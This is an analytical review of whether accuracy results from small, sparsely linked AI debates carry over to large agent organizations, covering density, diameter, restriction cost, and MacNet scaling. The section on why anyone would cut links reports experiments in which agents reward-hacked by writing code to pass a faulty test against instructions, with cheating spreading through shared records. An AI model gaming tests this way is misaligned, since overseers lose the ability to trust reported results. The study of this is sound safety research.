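# Do Findings on Communication Topology from Small AI Debates Hold for Large, Long-Running Agent Organizations?

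## The inference from small debates to large agent organizations

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents, each running on a language model, that read some of each other's output while working on the same task. Its builder has to decide which agents can read which others. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested several arrangements of six agents answering mathematics questions, and found that accuracy was about as high when each agent read two of the others as when it read all five.

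By late 2026 companies were running much larger groups of agents on much longer jobs, in one case a thousand agents for more than a day. If the small result carries over, an operator could cut most of the communication links in such an organization and lose little. Whether it carries over is unsettled and depends on several things the small experiments held fixed.

### Agents and the links between them

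An agent is a language model that reads inputs, reasons and acts in a loop. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as having four parts: a model, a set of actions it can take with tools, a memory, and a rule that chooses the next action based on the history. At each step the agent takes an action, such as running a search or editing a file, observes the result, and adds both to its history. The history and any messages from other agents share the model's context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once.

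The communication topology of a group is the graph of who can read whom. Agents are the nodes. In Li and colleagues' version a link between two agents means that each can read the answer the other gave in the previous round. The density of the graph is the number of links present divided by the number possible:

$$D = \frac{2|E|}{|V|(|V|-1)}$$

where $|V|$ is the number of agents and $|E|$ the number of links. A density of 1 means that every agent has a link to every other. Some authors count each direction separately, so that full connection among $n$ agents means $n(n-1)$ messages per round, as in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026). The density comes out the same either way.

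A network's diameter is the number of links on the shortest route between its two most distant agents. If agents read only their neighbors' latest answers, a fact moves one link per round, so it may take as many rounds as the diameter to reach everyone.

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists a few structures that recur in real systems: layered, centralized, decentralized, and the shared message pool. A centralized system usually has an orchestrator, an agent that divides the work among other agents and combines or checks their results. Kim and colleagues distinguish an orchestrator's communication (passing findings back and forth) from its coordination (deciding who works on what). A group could in principle lose much of its communication and keep its coordination.

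Message pools and code repositories are both kinds of shared state, meaning anything that several agents can read and write. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents work on one codebase, where they wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions. An agent that edits a file in effect leaves a message for every agent that later opens it, although a chart of who messages whom would show no link between them.

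### Debates and open-ended work

The small experiments mostly use multi-agent debate, in which all agents first answer the same question independently. Each agent then reads the answers of the agents it is linked to and revises its own, for one or more rounds. A majority vote settles any remaining disagreement. The tasks have a known right answer, and researchers still favor such tasks when they study sparse debate. The examples in the 2026 paper on trust-aware topology, for instance, are mathematical problems, logic questions and factual questions.

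Open-ended work, such as building a compiler or a game, has no single answer to vote on, and its parts must fit together in one product. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of up to 80 agents building a game over 12 hours. It contrasts this with a search for security flaws in software, where one agent's missed bug does not damage another agent's findings. The two tasks differ in interdependence, the degree to which one agent's correct decision depends on what other agents have decided. Two agents hunting bugs in separate files can ignore each other, though they will duplicate some effort, while two agents writing the combat rules and the inventory of one game must take each other's decisions into account.

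Such tasks also tend to have a longer horizon, meaning they take more steps or would take a skilled person more time. A debate question takes only a few rounds. The agents that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, took about 88 hours and sent 2.7 million messages, according to OpenAI figures quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026).

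### Why anyone would cut links

Limiting the links between agents saves money because the agents have less text to read. The other reason to limit them is safety, since links spread bad behavior as well as good work.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code always failed it, and told them not to special-case or bypass the tests. Agents could respond honestly, by submitting correct code and failing or by reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

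Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then varied what a shared record of teammates' work contained. Adding one cheat labeled as accepted by the system raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the model used for most of the experiments, and from 17% to 58% in another. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

For the larger test, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbors, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Which agents had a cheating neighbor depended on chance and on how each run unfolded, so this comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments in which Vaid wrote the record, but the effect is in the same direction. The result is also limited because every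 agent in the networks ran on one OpenAI model, and no agent cheated on a second problem. In the smaller setting, a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Cutting links might not stop cheating from spreading, since it spread through Vaid's networks even though they were already sparse, with 768 of 32,640 possible links (a density of about 0.02). Cutting links could also block useful messages. Where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating stood at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% where they stayed silent. A restriction's effect on the agents' work is a separate question from its effect on safety, and it matters because operators are unlikely to accept a restriction that ruins the work.

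### What the cost of restriction is

The cost of restriction is the performance of a group that may communicate freely minus the performance of the same group under the restriction, with the same computing budget for both. A bare comparison of "linked" and "unlinked" groups leaves out how each group organizes itself, so the definition needs one more symbol. Let $P(G, w)$ be a group's expected performance when it may use the links in graph $G$ and follows the way of working $w$: how it splits the task, who checks what, when it merges. Write $F$ for the free graph and $R$ for the restricted one. Then

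$$\text{cost} = P(F, w_F) - P(R, w_R)$$

and everything turns on what $w_R$ is allowed to be.

The same communication links could lead to very different losses, depending on whether the group reorganizes its work. Suppose 300 agents are writing a large program and each may open any file. A new rule then confines each agent to the files of its own ten-agent team, with team leads passing messages between teams. If the group keeps its old way of working ($w_R = w_F$), agents will rewrite functions that they can't see another team has already written, and the two versions will conflict when the teams merge their code. If the group reorganizes, the leads can settle the interfaces between parts before anyone writes code, and send a short notice when one changes.

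Call these the unreorganized and the reorganized cost. When $w_F$ is the best way of working for the free group, and $w_R$ in the reorganized case is the best for the restricted one, two things follow:

- The reorganized cost is never larger than the unreorganized cost, since the restricted group could always keep the old procedure if nothing better turned up.
- The reorganized cost is never below zero, since the free group could copy the restricted group by leaving its extra links unused.

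So if an experiment finds that removing links improves results, as some sparse debates have, the likely explanation (noise aside) is that the free group was using its links badly. This is plausible in a standard debate, because the procedure gives each agent every answer visible to it, including wrong ones. The argument assumes that agents can leave a link unused with no ill effect. Vaid's results cast some doubt on this, because a third of the agents who saw a rejected cheat did not disregard it, even though they had good reason to.

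An organization that runs for years would have time to adapt to a change in its communication graph, so someone deciding how to run it should mostly care about the harm that remains after it reorganizes. Li and colleagues measured something closer to the harm before any reorganization, because they changed the graph but kept the debate procedure, and even the first-round answers, the same.

The equal budget matters because an agent that reads less has more left over for its own reasoning. The extra communication is usually measured as coordination overhead, the additional turns or tokens a group uses compared with one agent doing the same task. Kim and colleagues put it at 263% for teams in which every agent could talk to every other. A comparison that lets the unrestricted group use more tokens will overstate the harm from restricting communication. Li and colleagues' comparison leaned that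 way, since their sparsest debates used a little over 40% fewer input tokens on the mathematics questions than the fully connected ones and could not use the saved tokens for more reasoning. At equal budgets, the sparse debates might have done better still.

### Five premises

The inference from small debates to large organizations needs all of the following.

1. Removing most of the links costs little or nothing in small debates.
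2. The cost stays small as the number of agents grows.
3. The cost stays small as the models get stronger.
4. The cost stays small as tasks get longer.
5. The links that the experimenters removed are the channel through which large organizations coordinate.

The inference is that hundreds of strong agents doing open-ended work for days or weeks would lose little if their operators cut most of the communication links between them.

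Li and colleagues assert premise 2 when they describe their method, writing that the findings "can be generalized" to any number of agents. They ran six agents, with some further runs on four, because larger groups cost too much. They are more careful in their limitations section, where they concede that they have no rigorous theory of why sparse debate works, that their graphs were static and regular (every agent had the same number of links), and that their choice of datasets limits how far the results generalize.

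Premise 3 is hard to judge in advance, because a stronger model may need less help from its neighbors or may get more out of what they send. Premise 4 faces a more definite objection. Kim and colleagues argue that in tasks with many steps of interaction, agents develop different pictures of the situation and errors cascade from one action to the next, whereas in a debate a vote might have removed them. They warn that researchers have tested multi-agent systems mostly on static questions, which can mislead about when collaboration helps.

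The conclusion also may not follow even if each premise holds separately. Separate experiments might show that restricting communication does little harm with 300 agents on short questions and with six agents on a week-long project. It could still do a lot of harm with 300 agents on a week-long project, where each agent has far more to keep up with. If a premise fails, restriction may still do little harm, but the debates are no guide to this, and the harm has to be estimated from other evidence.

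### From 6 agents to 300

The sparsest graph in Li and colleagues' main experiments was a ring, in which each agent reads its two neighbors. The table compares that ring with several graphs for 300 agents. In the star, one central agent is linked to all the others.

| Graph | Links | Density | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 agents, all-to-all | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 agents, ring | 6 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 300 agents, all-to-all | 44,850 | 1 | 1 |
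| 300 agents, ring | 300 | 0.007 | 150 |
| 300 agents, star | 299 | 0.007 | 2 |
| 300 agents, 40% of links placed at random | 17,940 | 0.4 | 2 |

Density alone predicts very little about a large group, and "equally sparse" has no single meaning when a ring of six agents grows to 300. If it means two neighbors each, the larger graph is a ring with a density of 0.007, and a fact may need 150 rounds to cross it. After ten rounds, an agent's answer could have influenced 20 of the 299 others, whereas three rounds are enough to reach everyone in the ring of six. If it means a density of 0.4, as in the small ring, each agent reads about 120 others, which few people would call sparse. A star of 300 agents has almost exactly the density of the large ring, but any message crosses it in two steps, although communication then depends on how much the agent in the middle can read and pass on.

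The fully connected baseline also changes with scale. Li and colleagues' mathematics prompts capped each answer at 100 words, so an agent in a full debate of six read up to 500 words of other agents' work per round. With 300 agents, it would read up to 29,900 words per round, which no sensible operator would require. Agents in a debate read all their neighbors' answers, whereas agents in a large organization with free communication may read anyone's work and choose what they need. Removing links could therefore do more harm in the organization than in the debate, even if the two graphs look alike, because it takes away access that agents use selectively rather than reading they are required to do.

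Premise 5 also raises the difficulty of deciding what counts as a link. In the thousand-agent run described in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026), a lead and 999 helpers produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. If a link means that one agent assigns work to another, the team is a star with a density of 0.002, far sparser than anything in the debate experiments. But the agents also claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database, and submitted their proofs to a common repository. If a link means that one agent could look up another's output there, the density is close to 1.

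## What small debates show about removing links

The first premise is that removing most of the links between a handful of debating agents reduces accuracy little or not at all. The measurements mostly support this. Explaining the result is harder, because accuracy would also stay the same if the removed links had never helped.

### One debate from start to finish

Suppose six agents, A to F, are linked in a ring and given a word problem whose answer is 18. In round 1, each agent works alone. A, B, C and D get 18, while E and F make the same mistake and get 16.

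In round 2, each agent receives the question again with its two neighbors' written solutions and gives an updated answer. E reads D's 18 and F's 16. F reads E's 16 and A's 18. If all the links were present, E and F would each have read four solutions ending in 18 and one ending in 16, and would probably have switched. In the ring, they may or may not switch. Further rounds repeat this step with the latest answers, and then the agents vote. Even if E and F never switch, 18 wins by four votes to two, the same result as if the agents had voted before reading each other's solutions.

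### Accuracy as the links disappear

Li and colleagues ran this procedure at four densities, from all 15 links down to the ring's six. GPT-3.5 answered competition problems from one algebra topic in MATH and grade-school word problems from GSM8K. GPT-4o answered problems with pictures from MathVista. Mistral 7B, a small open model, judged which of two chatbot replies was more helpful. Each GPT experiment used 100 questions, and each Mistral experiment used 500. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its first column shows the result of a majority vote over independent answers, with no debate.

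| Task and model | Vote only | Density 0.4 | Density 0.6 | Density 0.8 | Density 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, GPT-3.5 | 60.0 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 67.5 | 64.0 |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 86.5 | 83.5 | 84.5 |
| MathVista, GPT-4o | 53.0 | 59.4 | 55.4 | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| Helpfulness, Mistral 7B | 62.6 | 66.6 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 65.5 |

The ring saved 41.5% of input tokens on MATH and 43.6% on GSM8K. Accuracy showed no trend with density. A density of 0.6 gave the worst debate score on MATH and the best on GSM8K. When three more pairings of task and model are included, the ring matched or beat full connection in all seven, by about one point on average, while the graph with density 0.6 scored below full connection in five. The ring's results might hint at a small gain from cutting links, but the results at density 0.6 are hard to explain if fewer links are better.

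The differences are also small compared with the sampling error. With 100 questions, a score of 65% has a standard error of nearly five points from the choice of questions alone. Every graph was tested on the same questions, so some of that error cancels in the comparison. Li and colleagues report margins of 0.5 to 2.3 points for their debate scores on the two mathematics sets, but these appear to cover variation between repeated debates on the same questions, not the error from the choice of questions.

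They did remove one large source of noise. Let $S_G$ be the score under graph $G$, and $I$ the set of first-round answers. The variance of the score splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S_G) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S_G \mid I)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[S_G \mid I]\big)$$

The second part is the luck of the opening answers. If six agents happen to start well, any graph will look good. Li and colleagues observed that most of the variance came from these answers, so they generated one set and started every graph from it, which removes this source of variance from the comparison. However, the comparison holds only for that set, and another set might have favored a different graph.

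A larger experiment found slightly lower accuracy with fewer links. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* also used six GPT-3.5 agents, with 300 questions from each of three benchmarks. The ring scored 80.1% on GSM8K against 82.0% for full connection, 74.3% against 76.8% on logic questions, and 82.0% against 83.5% on commonsense questions. Two randomly chosen peers per agent did about as well as the ring. Each gap is within a couple of standard deviations, but full connection scored higher on all three benchmarks. The full debates also used more than three times as many tokens (14,800 per GSM8K question, against 4,200), so the gap might narrow if token use were equal.

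Estimates of the effect of cutting the links in a six-agent debate down to a ring range from a gain of about two points to a loss of two and a half. These effects are small enough for premise 1 to stand, at least for questions of this kind.

The more recent *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares seven rules for choosing which peers an agent reads. Eight agents answered questions from five benchmarks over 14 rounds, and each agent read two peers per round. One rule arranged the agents in a ring and kept their neighbors the same throughout. Another drew two new peers at random every round, and a third kept one neighbor and drew one peer at random. The others switched between these patterns or learned from practice questions which links to keep. With GPT-4o-mini, average accuracy ranged from 75.7% to 77.1% across the seven rules.

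Every rule gave each agent two peers out of seven, so the experiment does not measure the effect of density, but it provides some evidence about diameter. Information needs four exchanges to cross a ring of eight agents, and usually fewer when the peers change every round. The ring scored 76.3% and the random rule 76.9%, so how fast information could spread hardly mattered on these questions.

The length of the debate didn't matter much either. Stopping the random rule at round 3, after two exchanges, gave 77.3% for about a fifth of the tokens. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on three benchmarks with newer models up to GPT-5.6 Luna. On all three, GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly better at round 3 than at round 14. Stopping early saved tokens in every test but did not always preserve accuracy. GPT-4.1 scored 96.0% on GSM8K after the full debate and 91.3% at round 3.

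### Whether the links were worth anything

These findings are open to a serious objection. In a debate, every agent already has the whole question. A peer's message contains another attempt at it by a copy of the same model, and the agent reading it could have made that attempt itself. If such messages add almost nothing, removing them will do almost no harm, and the experiments have measured how little debate was adding. The findings would then not apply to groups whose members know different things.

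The way to test this is to compare debate with no debate. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) did so with five agents on seven benchmarks, using both dense and sparse debates. The best dense and sparse debates scored within about a point of each other, and both scored below a plain vote over the agents' opening answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the vote averaged 76.9%, the best dense debate 73.8% and the best sparse debate 73.3%. With the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4%, 69.3% and 69.9%.

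For Qwen, the averages overstate the vote's advantage over debate. Much of the gap comes from one benchmark, simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and two rounds of dense debate lowered accuracy to 76%. Across the other six benchmarks, the vote and that debate nearly tie, at 73.2% and 73.4%. For Llama, the vote still leads by about two and a half points without the arithmetic benchmark. So debate ranged from useless to mildly harmful, and it gave neither model a benefit that could be lost by removing links.

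Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason. Model an agent's belief as a stock of $A$ counts spread over the possible answers, with a share $p$ on the correct one. The agent gives the correct answer with probability $p$. After reading $n$ peers, it adds one count for each answer it has seen. If the peers are also right with probability $p$ on average, the agent's expected share on the correct answer after the update is

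$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{Ap + np}{A + n} = p$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Peers may push an individual agent toward the truth or away from it, but on average it stays where it was. This does not depend on the number of peers, $n$, so in this model an agent gains no more on average from reading two hundred peers than from reading two. Reading does make the agents' answers more alike, and a vote works best when the voters err independently, so debate can lower the group's accuracy without changing each agent's.

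The model assumes that agents count their peers' answers without judging the reasoning behind them. An agent that could recognize a sound argument would move toward the truth more often than away from it. Choi and colleagues simulated an extreme version of this ability, in which an agent never gave up a correct answer once it had reached one. Average accuracy for sparse debates with Qwen then rose to 82–84%, well above the vote. Real agents showed no such ability in these tests, where their mean accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round.

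Li and colleagues' table seems to contradict the objection, since debate beat voting by at least three points at every density on MATH and GSM8K. But debating agents also get a second try, which voters do not. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated the effect of trying again from the effect of reading peers' solutions. Ten agents answered a question and then revised twice. In one condition they read their peers' solutions before revising, and in another they saw only their own previous answer. Both conditions ended with a vote. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with awkwardly large numbers, and on difficult questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions.

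| Peers read per round | GSM-Hard (%) | MMLU-Hard (%) | Tokens per GSM-Hard question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.0 | 66.7 | 5,396 |
| 2 | 59.7 | 60.7 | 8,251 |
| 4 | 56.7 | 59.7 | 11,134 |
| 9 | 58.8 | 60.7 | 18,240 |

The last three rows show that seven of an agent's nine links can be removed without lowering accuracy, and the first row shows that the other two can be removed as well. Agreement did rise with density on MMLU-Hard. On average, 82% of the agents backed the most popular answer when each read two peers, and 90% did when each read nine.

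Revising alone also beat revising with all nine peers for the other two models on both question sets, although for Llama the margins were small enough to be due to chance. When Bertalanič and Fortuna gave agents their peers' solutions to different problems, the agents did better than with relevant solutions in five of six cases, including 63.2% against 58.8% for Qwen on GSM-Hard. This is strong evidence that the messages were not helping. The models were small, at seven or eight billion parameters, and the agents had no assigned roles.

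The few tests on larger models show similar results. When Choi and colleagues used a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, voting scored 94.3% on GSM8K and dense debate 94.0%. Sparse debate scored 84.3% after two rounds but 93.7% after three, so in this test the missing links seem to have done little except slow the debate. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared debate with a matched vote in 18 settings where no agent had false information, and found no detectable difference in 16 of them.

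When Choi and colleagues gave Qwen agents different roles (doctor, psychologist, mathematician and programmer), dense debate scored slightly higher than the vote on medical questions, 84.2% against 82.4%. On GSM8K, with a similar mix of roles, dense debate scored 80.3% and the vote 93.7%. On their one open-ended task, summarizing news articles, scores barely changed over three rounds. Every agent had the full article, though, so the objection applies to that result too.

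### Errors and corrections use the same links

A link may carry a lot of information and still have no net value if it passes on corrections and mistakes in roughly equal amounts. Removing it would then do no net harm, but that could change if the quality of the messages changed.

Suppose that only A and B in the ring have solved a harder problem, while the other four agree on the same wrong answer. With every link present, A reads one solution that supports its own and four that contradict it. In the ring, A reads one of each and is more likely to keep its answer. But D and E, on the opposite side of the ring, read only wrong solutions in round 2. With every link present, they would have read both correct ones.

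Li and colleagues gave an agent between two and five solutions, some right and some wrong, to each of three GSM8K questions and sampled its response 100 times. Reading more solutions helped when most were right, but sharply lowered the chance of a correct answer when most were wrong. Three questions is a small sample, but the pattern is consistent with the two effects cancelling out across a benchmark.

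Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, planted errors and insights in a group of six GPT-3.5 agents. They took 500 exam questions that the group had answered correctly, forced one agent to give a wrong answer, and recorded how often the group's final answer changed. They then took 500 questions the group had got wrong and gave one agent the correct answer.

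The measure of influence averages these flips over the agents, dividing each agent's contribution by the square root of its number of links. Reducing the full graph to a chain cut the influence of a planted error by up to 19%. Building the chain up to a full graph raised the influence of a planted insight by 10.5%. Because the measure gives less weight to well-connected agents, the raw difference between the graphs must have been larger in both cases. Without planted answers, accuracy was highest with more links than the chain but fewer than the full graph.

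In a separate comparison using GPT-4o on six benchmarks, Shen and colleagues found that a chain averaged 84.5%, a random graph 85.3% and a complete graph 82.2%. Most of the complete graph's deficit came from mathematics and code. On GSM8K it scored 80.1%, below the 82.3% of a single agent. Agents in these networks pass messages in only one direction, and a summarizing agent gives the final answer, so the scores are not strictly comparable with those from debates.

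Dense links do the most damage when the agents share a mistake. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) reports on groups in which one agent had independent evidence and the others had evidence that tended to be wrong in the same cases. Among five-agent groups, those linked in a ring scored 58.3%, those linked in a star 57.0%, and those fully connected 51.6%. In a group of three, a third round of messages raised both the share of wrong answers that agents corrected, from 18% to 44%, and the share of right answers that they abandoned, from under 2% to over 21%.

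Communication can also help, depending on how many agents are misinformed. In the misinformation experiments, debate was never significantly better than voting when one agent had false information, and on ethical questions it was worse for all three models. When most of the agents were misinformed, debate beat voting by up to 24 percentage points for two of the models, because the correctly informed minority could still persuade agents it could not outvote.

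Errors spread along links partly because of the debate procedure, which a group can change. Choi and colleagues tried two changes. In one, an agent kept its answer if it had matched the previous round's majority; in the other, each agent adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Both changes helped dense and sparse debates, but they helped the dense ones more. With these changes, dense debates scored between 0.5 and 1.2 points higher than sparse ones on average, both after two rounds and after five. That lead is too small to prove much, but it is in the direction we would expect from the definition of cost if a group uses its extra links well. Even the improved debates did no better than the plain vote.

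### When no agent holds the whole question

Suppose instead that each of six agents holds one digit of a six-digit code, and the task is to state the code. With every link present, one exchange is enough. If F loses its links, the other five can assemble five digits and guess the sixth, and they will be right one time in ten. Neither a stronger model nor a larger budget would improve those odds. In the word problem, cutting F off would have removed one wrong vote.

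Even here, most of the links can be removed. A star with five links collects all six digits, and a ring does so in three rounds if agents pass on the digits they have heard as well as their own. The group must keep at least one route to every digit, so the harm from removing a link depends almost entirely on which link it is, and the number of links matters little.

Most experiments of this kind do not change the links. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 tasks for *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. The tasks use a design that social psychologists introduced in 1985 to study how human groups pool information (*Consilience*, 2026). All the agents share some facts, which favor a wrong option. Each agent also has facts that the others lack, and these point to the right option only when combined.

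In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. The shared facts favor going west over a bridge or east through a tunnel, and count against a hill to the north, where a mudslide has blocked the walking trails. One agent knows that the water level is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. None of these four facts rules out an option alone, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel. That leaves the hill, which is still reachable by road.

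Across 15 models, groups averaged 30.1% after discussion, while single agents given all the facts averaged 80.7%. Discussion helped, but the groups missed most of its possible benefit. In tests on 18 of the tasks, GPT-4.1 agents scored 3.7% after an ordinary discussion and 92.6% when every agent had to state all it knew in its first message.

Those two figures show how badly a simple link-cutting experiment could mislead. Cutting every link during the ordinary discussions would have lowered the score by at most 3.7 points, while the groups that disclosed their facts would have lost most of their 92.6 points. Links can be valuable without full disclosure too. When Li, Naito and Shirado asked each agent to share one or two relevant facts per round, along with a reason why the leading option might be wrong, GPT-4.1 reached 80%. A measured loss near zero may therefore mean that the group with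 intact links had not learned to use them, and that an organization that had learned would lose far more.

Discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although the tasks differed between the two group sizes.

In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided data, rather than clues, among the agents. In the simplest of the 30 tasks, each agent holds part of a list of numbers and the group must find the largest. In harder tasks, such as sorting the whole list, any agent's part of the answer may depend on data held by any other. The agents worked in groups of 2 to 100 and decided for themselves what to send and to whom. The three models tested had average success rates of 36.9%, 16.9% and 8.2%. With one of them, even pairs of agents had success rates 15% to 49% lower, in relative terms, than a single agent with all the data.

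The agents in the two experiments failed at different stages. Li, Naito and Shirado's agents reasoned well once the facts had been shared, but failed to share them. Liu and colleagues' agents exchanged information actively and often gathered enough of it, but then failed to combine it correctly. The tasks probably explain the difference, since four clues about an evacuation are easier to put together than dozens of fragments of a list. In both experiments the agents needed each other's messages, unlike the agents in a debate, but made poor use of them.

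Neither experiment removed links, so neither directly measures the harm from restricting them. The echo-chamber experiment did remove links among agents with different evidence, and the sparser graphs performed better. But each of its agents could attempt an answer from the information it already had, and the danger was that the majority's shared error would override the one independent agent's answer. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) found that when a whole network had to agree on something, such as a leader, only the fully connected graph reached agreement consistently.

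## Large agent networks and the difficulty of merging work

Premise 2 is that removing links does little harm, however many agents there are. The debates described so far had at most ten agents, so they cannot show whether this is true of larger groups. Two studies tested several topologies in far larger groups, one with about two thousand agents and the other with up to 512. These agents wrote software and made plans as well as answering questions, so they often had to combine their results, whereas agents in a debate could have voted on an answer.

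### How MacNet passes work along

*Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduced a system called MacNet. It arranges agents in a directed acyclic network, where work moves along one-way links and never loops back. Each node has an agent called an actor, which produces the work, and each link has an agent called a critic, which reviews what passes along it. The work, which Qian and colleagues call an artifact, can be anything from a multiple-choice answer to a whole code repository.

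Suppose three actors, A, B and C, have to write a calculator program, and the links run from A to B, A to C and B to C.

1. A writes a first version.
2. The critic between A and B reads it and tells B what to improve, perhaps that dividing by zero crashes the program. B writes a new version. The critic and the actor can repeat this up to three times.
3. C waits until B has finished, because it has a link from both A and B. It then has to combine what arrives over the two links into one program, again with a critic's advice on each.

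This is called topological order: no actor starts until every actor upstream of it has finished.

Only the finished artifact moves on. C sees B's program but not the conversation that produced it. This matters most for the last actor in a fully connected network, who has the most to read. Let $n$ be the number of actors, $m$ the maximum number of exchanges on a link, $i$ the average length of an instruction and $s$ the average length of an artifact. Leaving aside a small fixed amount for the task description, the last actor's reading if whole conversations moved on would be

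$$(2m-1)(i+s)\left(\frac{n(n-1)}{2} + 2(n-2)\right)$$

and when only artifacts move on it is

$$m(i+s)\big((n-1) + 2(n-2)\big)$$

The first expression contains $n(n-1)/2$ because the network has that many links, and the conversation on each link would eventually reach the last actor. The second contains $n-1$ because the last actor now deals only with its own incoming links. The term $2(n-2)$ in both seems to cover combining the $n-1$ incoming artifacts, which takes $n-2$ merges of two artifacts each.

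If $m = 3$ and an instruction plus an artifact counts as one unit, doubling the network from 32 to 64 actors roughly quadruples what the last actor reads, from 2,780 units to 10,700, when actors pass on their conversations. When they pass on only artifacts, the reading roughly doubles, from 273 units to 561.

The saving applies only to what a single actor reads. The whole network still needs at least two rounds of interaction per link, or 4,032 rounds for 64 fully connected actors, so total work still grows with the square of $n$. But MacNet shows that an operator can restrict communication by limiting what each link carries, without removing links.

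### What "over a thousand agents" counts

The largest MacNet network had 64 actors. If every pair of actors is linked, there are 2,016 links, each with its own critic, for a total of 2,080 agents. A chain, star or tree of 64 actors has only 63 links, so it has 127 agents. The claim that MacNet supports over a thousand agents is therefore true of its densest networks, where almost all the agents are critics that each review the work passing between one pair of actors.

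This way of counting makes it hard to measure the cost of restriction, because removing a link from MacNet also removes the critic agent that works on it. Cutting the full network of 64 actors down to a chain would remove 1,953 critics, or 94% of the agents. If quality then fell, the cause could be less communication or fewer agents doing the work. This report's definition of cost separates the two by requiring equal computing budgets.

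### Whether density helped

Qian and colleagues compared six topologies, but with about four actors in each, all running on GPT-3.5. In the star, one actor passes its artifact to all the others. The mesh has every possible link, the random network is a mesh with some links removed, and the layered network passes work from one row of actors to the next. The actors answered exam questions from MMLU, wrote short programming functions and complete software projects, and composed sentences that had to use a given set of concepts. Each score runs from 0 to 1.

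| Topology | Exam questions | Short functions | Software projects | Sentences | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.688 | 0.524 | 0.805 | 0.591 | 0.652 |
| Mesh | 0.683 | 0.512 | 0.779 | 0.553 | 0.632 |
| Star | 0.446 | 0.555 | 0.768 | 0.738 | 0.627 |
| Chain | 0.663 | 0.372 | 0.806 | 0.590 | 0.608 |
| Tree | 0.342 | 0.488 | 0.804 | 0.772 | 0.602 |
| Layered | 0.278 | 0.494 | 0.762 | 0.718 | 0.563 |

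The averages do not support Qian and colleagues' argument that density improves average performance, with the mesh ahead of the tree and the tree ahead of the chain. The tree scored slightly below the chain. With four actors, the chain, star and tree all have three links, so density cannot explain any difference among them. The layered network did worst despite having at least as many links as those three, and the random network did best with fewer links than the mesh.

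The claim does hold if we average within families of topologies. The chain scores 0.608, the star and tree average 0.614, and the three denser networks average 0.616. But these gaps are tiny, and the three denser networks include both the best and the worst topologies.

The ranking also depends heavily on the exam questions, where scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.28, the lowest being close to what guessing among four options would give. Without those questions, the order becomes tree (0.688), star (0.687), layered (0.658), random (0.640), mesh (0.615) and chain (0.589). The tree moves from fifth place to first, and the mesh from second to fifth. With so few actors, the arrangement of the links seems to matter more than their number, and the best arrangement changes with the task. These results are only weak evidence about how hundreds of agents would perform.

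### The growth curve

Qian and colleagues then doubled the number of actors repeatedly, from 1 to 64, and described the average quality under each topology with a logistic curve:

$$f(|V|) = \frac{\gamma}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log|V| - \alpha)}} + \delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of actors, $\delta$ is the level the curve starts from, $\gamma$ is how far it rises, $\alpha$ marks the halfway point on the logarithmic scale, and $\beta$ sets how steep the rise is. Quality grows slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. Most topologies leveled off at around a hundred agents, and Qian and colleagues suggest 16 actors as a reasonable size. Sixteen fully connected actors make 136 agents, while 64 make 2,080, about 15 times as many, for little extra quality. The larger network shows that the procedure can run with that many agents, but it doesn't show that the work benefits from them.

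The formula also has four free parameters for each topology and is fitted to only seven network sizes, so it would match almost any set of scores that rose once and then flattened.

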